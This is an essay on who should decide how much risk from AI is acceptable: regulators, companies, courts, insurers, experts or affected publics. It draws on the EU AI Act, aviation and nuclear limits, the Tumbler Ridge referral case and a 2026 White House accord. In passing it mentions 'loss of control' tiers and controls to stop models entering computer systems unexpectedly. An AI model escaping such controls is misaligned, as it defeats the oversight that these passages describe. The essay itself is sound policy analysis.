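The EU's AI Act requires a judgement about risk but doesn't set a numerical limit. Article 9 covers high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. Its fifth paragraph, quoted by Koessler and colleagues, requires that the residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole "is judged to be acceptable".

Suppose a system that sorts emergency patients misses 1 urgent case in 500. One developer might accept this because hospital staff miss 1 in 300, while another might reject it because a more expensive system misses only 1 in 1,000. The paragraph's wording would allow either conclusion.

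The most powerful general-purpose models come under separate rules, and a code of practice sets out how developers can comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, publicly summarizes the safety framework the company keeps under the code. If the residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI doesn't release the model without further safeguards. If it accepts the risk, it records its reasons and the conditions that might invalidate them.

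OpenAI's framework sorts models into three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control. The company decides whether a model has reached a tier by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and adds safety margins. It has no such tiers yet for harmful manipulation, where it expects to rely more on monitoring after release. The framework counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm, but sets no acceptable probability for such an incident.

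Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a single numerical threshold in a law that covers hiring, medicine and general-purpose chatbots, especially when many of the harms are to rights. A written justification also gives a regulator something to challenge. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places the choice of criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risks. A developer that first estimates the residual risk and then decides what is acceptable can choose a standard that its product already meets.

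### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation's numerical limit for failures that would prevent a safe landing is one in a billion per flight hour. No manufacturer could confirm with test flights that an aircraft meets this limit. By the rule of three, confirming it would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 800 years for 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day.

Engineers have to calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation is hard to apply to AI because a second copy of a language model that checks the first may make the same mistake. Multiplying their error rates could therefore make the pair look far safer than it is.

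The warning against copying aviation comes from a discussion that the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute organised at the AI Action Summit. An article on the OECD's website, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports the discussion but doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's official view. Participants gave the warning because advanced AI is new and keeps changing, which leaves little data on past incidents, and because it has so many uses that its risks are hard to estimate. They also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it.

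Some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a fair reply to the point about novelty, because regulators can set a provisional numerical limit and revise it as evidence accumulates. But it doesn't address AI's range of uses, since a reactor has one main purpose. A provisional limit therefore seems more practical for a single use of AI, such as sorting emergency patients, than for a general-purpose model.

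A regulator who wanted to copy another industry's limit would also have to choose which industry. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in a million, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

Shipping regulators borrowed a ratio from aviation rather than a probability. They calculated aviation's benefit per death, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue is a poor measure of AI's value to society because it would include the subscription fees for a chatbot but miss most of the value of a scientific discovery that somebody made with its help.

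## Who should decide

At present AI companies make many of the choices about acceptable risk themselves, and some of these concern individual crimes, not catastrophes.

### A threshold for calling the police

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Months earlier, the killer had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems flagged the account, and staff reviewed it and banned the user but did not tell the police. According to *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), a CIVICUS Lens interview with Harvard research fellow Caio Machado, the company now faces 38 lawsuits over this in an American federal court, including one from the province's government.

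The plaintiffs allege that some staff wanted to alert the police and that company leaders overruled them. OpenAI says the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral at the time. It has since revised the threshold under pressure from the Canadian government and says it would now report the same activity. Machado objects that the company could change its threshold again, and that no independent body can review its decisions or penalise it for breaking its promise.

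A lower threshold for reporting users to the police isn't obviously better. Someone who discusses violence may be writing fiction or describing a fear, and a broad duty to report would send many such conversations to the police. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but we can't tell from that figure how many real threats it missed or how many harmless users it reported. Neither the people harmed by missed threats nor the users wrongly reported had a vote on the threshold.

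### Developers and risk hacking

The best argument for letting developers decide is that they know their own systems. They can see how people use a chatbot and change its behaviour within days. A legislator who wanted to set a referral threshold would first have to ask the company what the relevant conversations look like.

The main objection to letting a company decide is that it pays for caution, while other people suffer much of the harm. The company can also make a risk look smaller, without lying, by choosing a convenient interpretation of it. Gasiola and colleagues warn about this kind of risk hacking.

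Suppose a company checks 200,000 conversations with its chatbot and finds two serious injuries. The chatbot has 50 million conversations a year. The company could report an optimistic figure based on the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval, or a pessimistic one based on the upper limit.

| Reading of the same data | Figure |
|---|---|
| Optimistic limit, per conversation | About 1 in 830,000 |
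| Best estimate, per conversation | 1 in 100,000 |
| Best estimate, whole year | 500 injuries |
| Pessimistic limit, whole year | About 1,800 injuries |

A company that wants a low classification would choose the top row. It could do even better by checking fewer conversations. If it had checked only 20,000, it would have had about an 82% chance of finding no injuries, and could then have reported a frequency of zero.

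The EU's AI Act lets companies judge the risks of their own systems in several cases. They can exempt some systems from the high-risk class, and some of the Act's bans depend on an estimate of harm. For example, the Act bans a system that exploits people's vulnerabilities only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and the company has to make the initial assessment.

Regulators, on the other hand, may be tempted to choose a pessimistic reading because it brings more systems under their supervision. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. That would show everyone all four rows, but somebody would still have to choose which row to compare with the legal limit. It would be safer to choose it before anyone collects the data.

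### Regulators in other industries

In older industries, governments usually set the limits and companies have to prove they meet them. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found this pattern in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. The American nuclear regulator, for instance, expects operators to show that the chance of damage to the reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 a year and the chance of a large release of radiation is below 1 in a million. Operators also need a licence and must undergo regular inspections. The American food regulator checks pesticide residues against official limits and inspects food businesses.

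France's limit for reactor failure is 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times stricter than the American one. Both countries have excellent nuclear engineers, so the difference probably reflects how cautious each government wanted to be.

Legislators have a strong claim to decide what risk from AI is acceptable because voters can remove them. Their rules also bind every company in the country, including the one that would gain most from being careless. However, Sharma (2025) argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that government lacks the speed and expertise to solve the problem alone, and that at its worst it gives in to industry lobbying.

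Governments also tend to act late. Behrens and Özcan note that several industries got risk thresholds only after a well-known disaster. The United States introduced safety rules for its federal dams in 1978, after a series of failures, including the Teton Dam's collapse in 1976. A government that waited for a comparable AI disaster before setting a limit would act too late to protect the victims.

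Dividing the work this way doesn't prevent risk hacking, because the company still produces the evidence. The nuclear regulator's limit works only if the regulator also controls how operators calculate the probability.

### Courts and insurers

Courts can act without a new law, and they can force a company to disclose what it knows. British Columbia obtained the Tumbler Ridge killer's chat logs only through a lawsuit, after OpenAI refused to share them. Florida and eight other American states are also suing the company over alleged harm to young users and its statements about ChatGPT's safety.

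But a court usually acts after the injury and hears only the cases that somebody brings. Sharma adds that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies. Negligence law may also fit AI agents badly, because liability depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether that test is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger to third parties. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, thinks liability could restrain AI companies, but only if the law changes.

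Even a company that had to pay for every injury would have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because it can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million.

Insurers could help by refusing to cover careless companies or by charging them more. They have good reason to estimate risks accurately, since they lose money if they guess too low. But this applies only to losses they might have to pay for. If a hiring tool rejects people because of their ethnicity and none of them finds out, the insurer has no claims to pay.

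### Whether those who know most should decide

The case for technical experts can be set out as an argument:

1. Some people know much more than others about what AI systems can do and how likely they are to cause harm.
2. People who know more about a risk make better decisions about it.
3. Whoever would make the better decision should have the authority to make it.
4. Therefore, experts should decide how much risk is acceptable.

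Sharma's proposal gives experts much of this authority. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and the profession would write technical and ethical standards for each field and police itself. A licensed engineer could cite professional rules to refuse an unsafe order. But engineers would still depend on the companies for their salaries, and a profession that polices itself may protect its members.

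More knowledge doesn't always lead to better decisions about acceptable risk. An engineer may know how many dangerous models a test will miss, but has no special knowledge of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. This is the problem of inductive risk again. Experts have a much stronger claim to decide how to build a safe system than to decide how safe it has to be.

The philosopher David Estlund argues that even if experts would make better decisions, that alone doesn't give them the right to decide. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he calls the step from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and answers the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know better than you what you should eat, but can't order you to eat it.

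Estlund thinks authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Any group of experts will fail this test, because somebody can reasonably suspect the group of an undetected bias. The suspicion is easy to understand with AI, since many leading experts work for the companies whose products they would judge.

We obey air traffic controllers, but their authority doesn't come from expertise alone, because a legislature gave them their powers and can take them away. Expertise still matters on Estlund's account. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance, so a democracy that ignored its engineers would weaken its claim to authority.

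### Mistaken fears and different values

Another argument for letting experts decide is that the public fears the wrong things. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people judge a danger by how easily they can picture it and often ignore how unlikely it is. A government that followed their fears would spend heavily on dramatic but improbable dangers and neglect common ones. He wanted officials to rely more on experts and cost-benefit analysis.

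In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described how groups of people had ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts put it 20th. The experts' judgements followed yearly deaths. The lay judgements also reflected dread, the possibility of catastrophe, and the threat to future generations, so the two groups meant partly different things by risk.

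In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues criticised Sunstein's book, arguing that people's fears follow their ideas of a good society. For example, someone who distrusts big business is more likely than someone who values free enterprise to fear industrial pollution. If so, leaving the decision to experts would settle a dispute about values without anybody debating it. Sunstein replied that people can still be wrong about the facts, whatever values led them to their beliefs.

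Both sides are probably right about some fears. One way to tell a factual mistake from a value judgement is to correct the facts and see whether the person still objects. Suppose someone opposes a chatbot because they think it injures one user in 100. If they drop their objection on learning that the rate is 1 in 250,000, it was based on a factual mistake. If they still object because the injuries fall on people in crisis, they are making a judgement about fairness that no expert can correct.

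The test works less well if Kahan is right that people also doubt facts that don't suit their values. Surveys usually don't include it. The Australians who wanted AI to be as safe as flying may have misjudged the risks, or they may have thought that no company should risk their lives.

### A say for those who bear the risk

A different argument starts from exposure to the danger:

1. AI systems expose people to risks of serious harm that they did not choose.
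2. Nobody may expose others to such a risk without giving them a say in it.
3. Therefore, the people exposed should have a say in how much risk is acceptable.

Having "a say" can't mean that each person has a veto, since one pedestrian could then stop all traffic. But if everyone had an equal vote, a small group at high risk could have too little influence. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 50 million users, the 50,000 in crisis would have 0.1% of the votes.

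The general public and the people most exposed to a technology's risks are separate candidates for deciding which risks are acceptable. The public can weigh the technology's benefits against its dangers, because its members receive most of the benefits and would pay for the precautions. But a majority may accept a convenient product that injures a minority. The people most exposed have the strongest reason to follow the issue closely, and they know things that outsiders miss. If they decided alone, though, they might give too little weight to what everyone else would lose. They can also be hard to identify before anyone is hurt.

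The victims at Tumbler Ridge lived in Canada, which has no binding AI law, and the company that set the referral threshold is American. If exposure to a risk is what entitles people to a say in it, the Canadians were as entitled as any American, but American legislators answer only to American voters. Canada can influence an American company by setting conditions for doing business there. Smaller countries have less power to do this, and no country can use such conditions to stop a catastrophe that begins in another country's data centre.

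Future people are harder to represent because they can't vote, testify or sue. A government can appoint someone to speak for them, as Wales did when it created a Future Generations Commissioner in 2015. The commissioner can safely assume that future people would object to a ruined planet, but can't ask them how much medical progress they would give up to make that slightly less likely. Future people also can't dismiss a commissioner who guesses wrong.

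Defenders of giving affected people a say could plausibly reply that future people only need to have their interests considered. But this makes their argument much weaker, because a committee of experts could consider everyone's interests without consulting anyone. For people alive now, at least, asking them what they want is usually better than guessing.

### What 166 experts preferred

Few AI experts surveyed about who should set thresholds wanted to leave it to any one group. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 people in 2024, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

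| Who should set the thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts also strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They preferred to have accredited third parties (1.28) rather than the companies themselves (0.79) check whether a system has crossed a threshold. Participants from private companies were less supportive than everyone else of requiring a company to notify an independent public body when its model exceeds a capability threshold (an average of 0.5, compared with 1.33).

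When asked whose input should count, participants ranked academic and research institutions first (1.43). People most affected by the risks scored 1.04, and the general public came last with 0.66. Some participants warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. But about a quarter of those who gave their sector were academics, so the ranking may partly reflect experts' trust in people like themselves.

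A public consultation ran alongside the survey, but only 45 people took part, and at least three of them had also answered the survey. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment and eight stressed public consultation. The participants chose to respond to a notice that the OECD promoted through its website, email and LinkedIn, so their answers are useful for ideas but are very weak evidence of public opinion.

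Although the panel is popular, the hardest part, choosing a threshold, is still unresolved. Schuett and colleagues found no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold, and a panel whose members disagree needs a rule for reaching a decision.

### How the weights change the policy

A simulation shows how much such a rule can matter. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of policies against each of three harms that generative AI might do through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Ordinary people had suggested the policies. The 31 policies for political manipulation can be combined in about 2 billion ways, so a search program tested only promising combinations.

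Each combination received a score:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public priority.

The researchers estimated the harm reduction by having a language model rewrite short stories about the harm as if the policies were in force. They then compared how severe and widespread the harm seemed before and after, using a model whose ratings they had checked against people's. They also estimated the costs, and members of the public rated how far they agreed with each policy and how urgent it was. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each part counts. The table gives averages for the three harms, with severity on a five-point scale.

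| What counts | Weights (α, β, γ) | Policies chosen | Fall in perceived severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm only | 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |
| Mostly harm | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm and cost | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm and public priorities | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |
| Mostly public priorities | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 |
| Mostly cost | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 |

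With harm and cost weighted equally, the program chose a single policy against political manipulation, which was to make technology companies be open about the data they collect and use. When only harm counted, it chose 11 policies on average, compared with three under equal weights, but the larger set reduced perceived severity by only 0.09 points more.

The formula contains value judgements besides the weights. Barnett and colleagues add up the costs of all the policies in a combination but average their public ratings. Adding a fairly popular policy to a very popular one therefore raises the cost and lowers the public score. If they had added up the ratings as well, giving more weight to the public would have favoured combinations with more policies.

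When the program took cost into account, it also excluded any policy that a member of the research team judged legally or technically impossible. The public gave legal action against news organisations that spread fake news a score of about 14 out of 21, but the team ruled it out. Such a law could threaten press freedom, so there are good reasons to exclude it. Still, one expert could veto a policy however many members of the public supported it.

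The figures reflect a language model's ratings of how serious a story is, so they don't show which policies would work. The model's severity ratings matched people's average ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.79), but in an earlier set of ratings, individual people barely agreed with one another. Barnett and colleagues suggest using the results as a starting point for deliberation, which seems about right. A panel could use the table to debate the weights instead of debating 31 policies at once.

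### Analysis and deliberation together

A 1983 National Research Council report separated assessing risks from managing them. The Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended bringing more people into the assessment itself, with analysis and deliberation informing each other throughout. The people affected by a decision would help define the problem before experts decided what to measure, and would return to it as results came in.

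Former chatbot users who had been in crisis might ask the analysts to count lost friendships as well as injuries. The analysts could then report that nobody has reliable data on friendships and that a study would take a year. The group would have to decide whether to wait, a decision neither side could make well alone.

This approach includes each kind of knowledge, but it is slow, and people with spare time or a paid lobbyist can dominate the meetings. Participants may also fail to agree, so an official or a legislature still has to end the discussion and take responsibility for the result.

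AI companies have tried simpler forms of public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle from this project, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people in several countries about how its models should behave, and changed parts of its published rules as a result.

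These trials show that ordinary people can write usable rules and that a company can train a model on them without making it less capable. They gave the public much less authority than a panel would have, because each company chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. They also concerned how a chatbot should behave, and neither company asked participants to set a limit on the risk of a catastrophe.

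### The White House Accord

A major recent agreement in the United States also leaves most decisions to the companies. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Its supporters call it "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

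The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

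The controls are meant to monitor whether models behave as intended in critical areas and to stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Using an external auditor is better than having a company check only itself. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the concern is reasonable. The companies have agreed to hire an auditor, but the listed commitments don't require accreditation, which the experts in the threshold survey wanted.

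An auditor also needs a standard to judge the company against. A financial auditor checks a firm's accounts against rules that the firm did not write. The listed commitments refer to each company's internal standards and set no limit on acceptable risk, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules even if those rules allow far too much danger. Congress could set a common limit, since the accord leaves room for federal legislation, but for now a company can pass the audit even if no one outside it has agreed to the risk.
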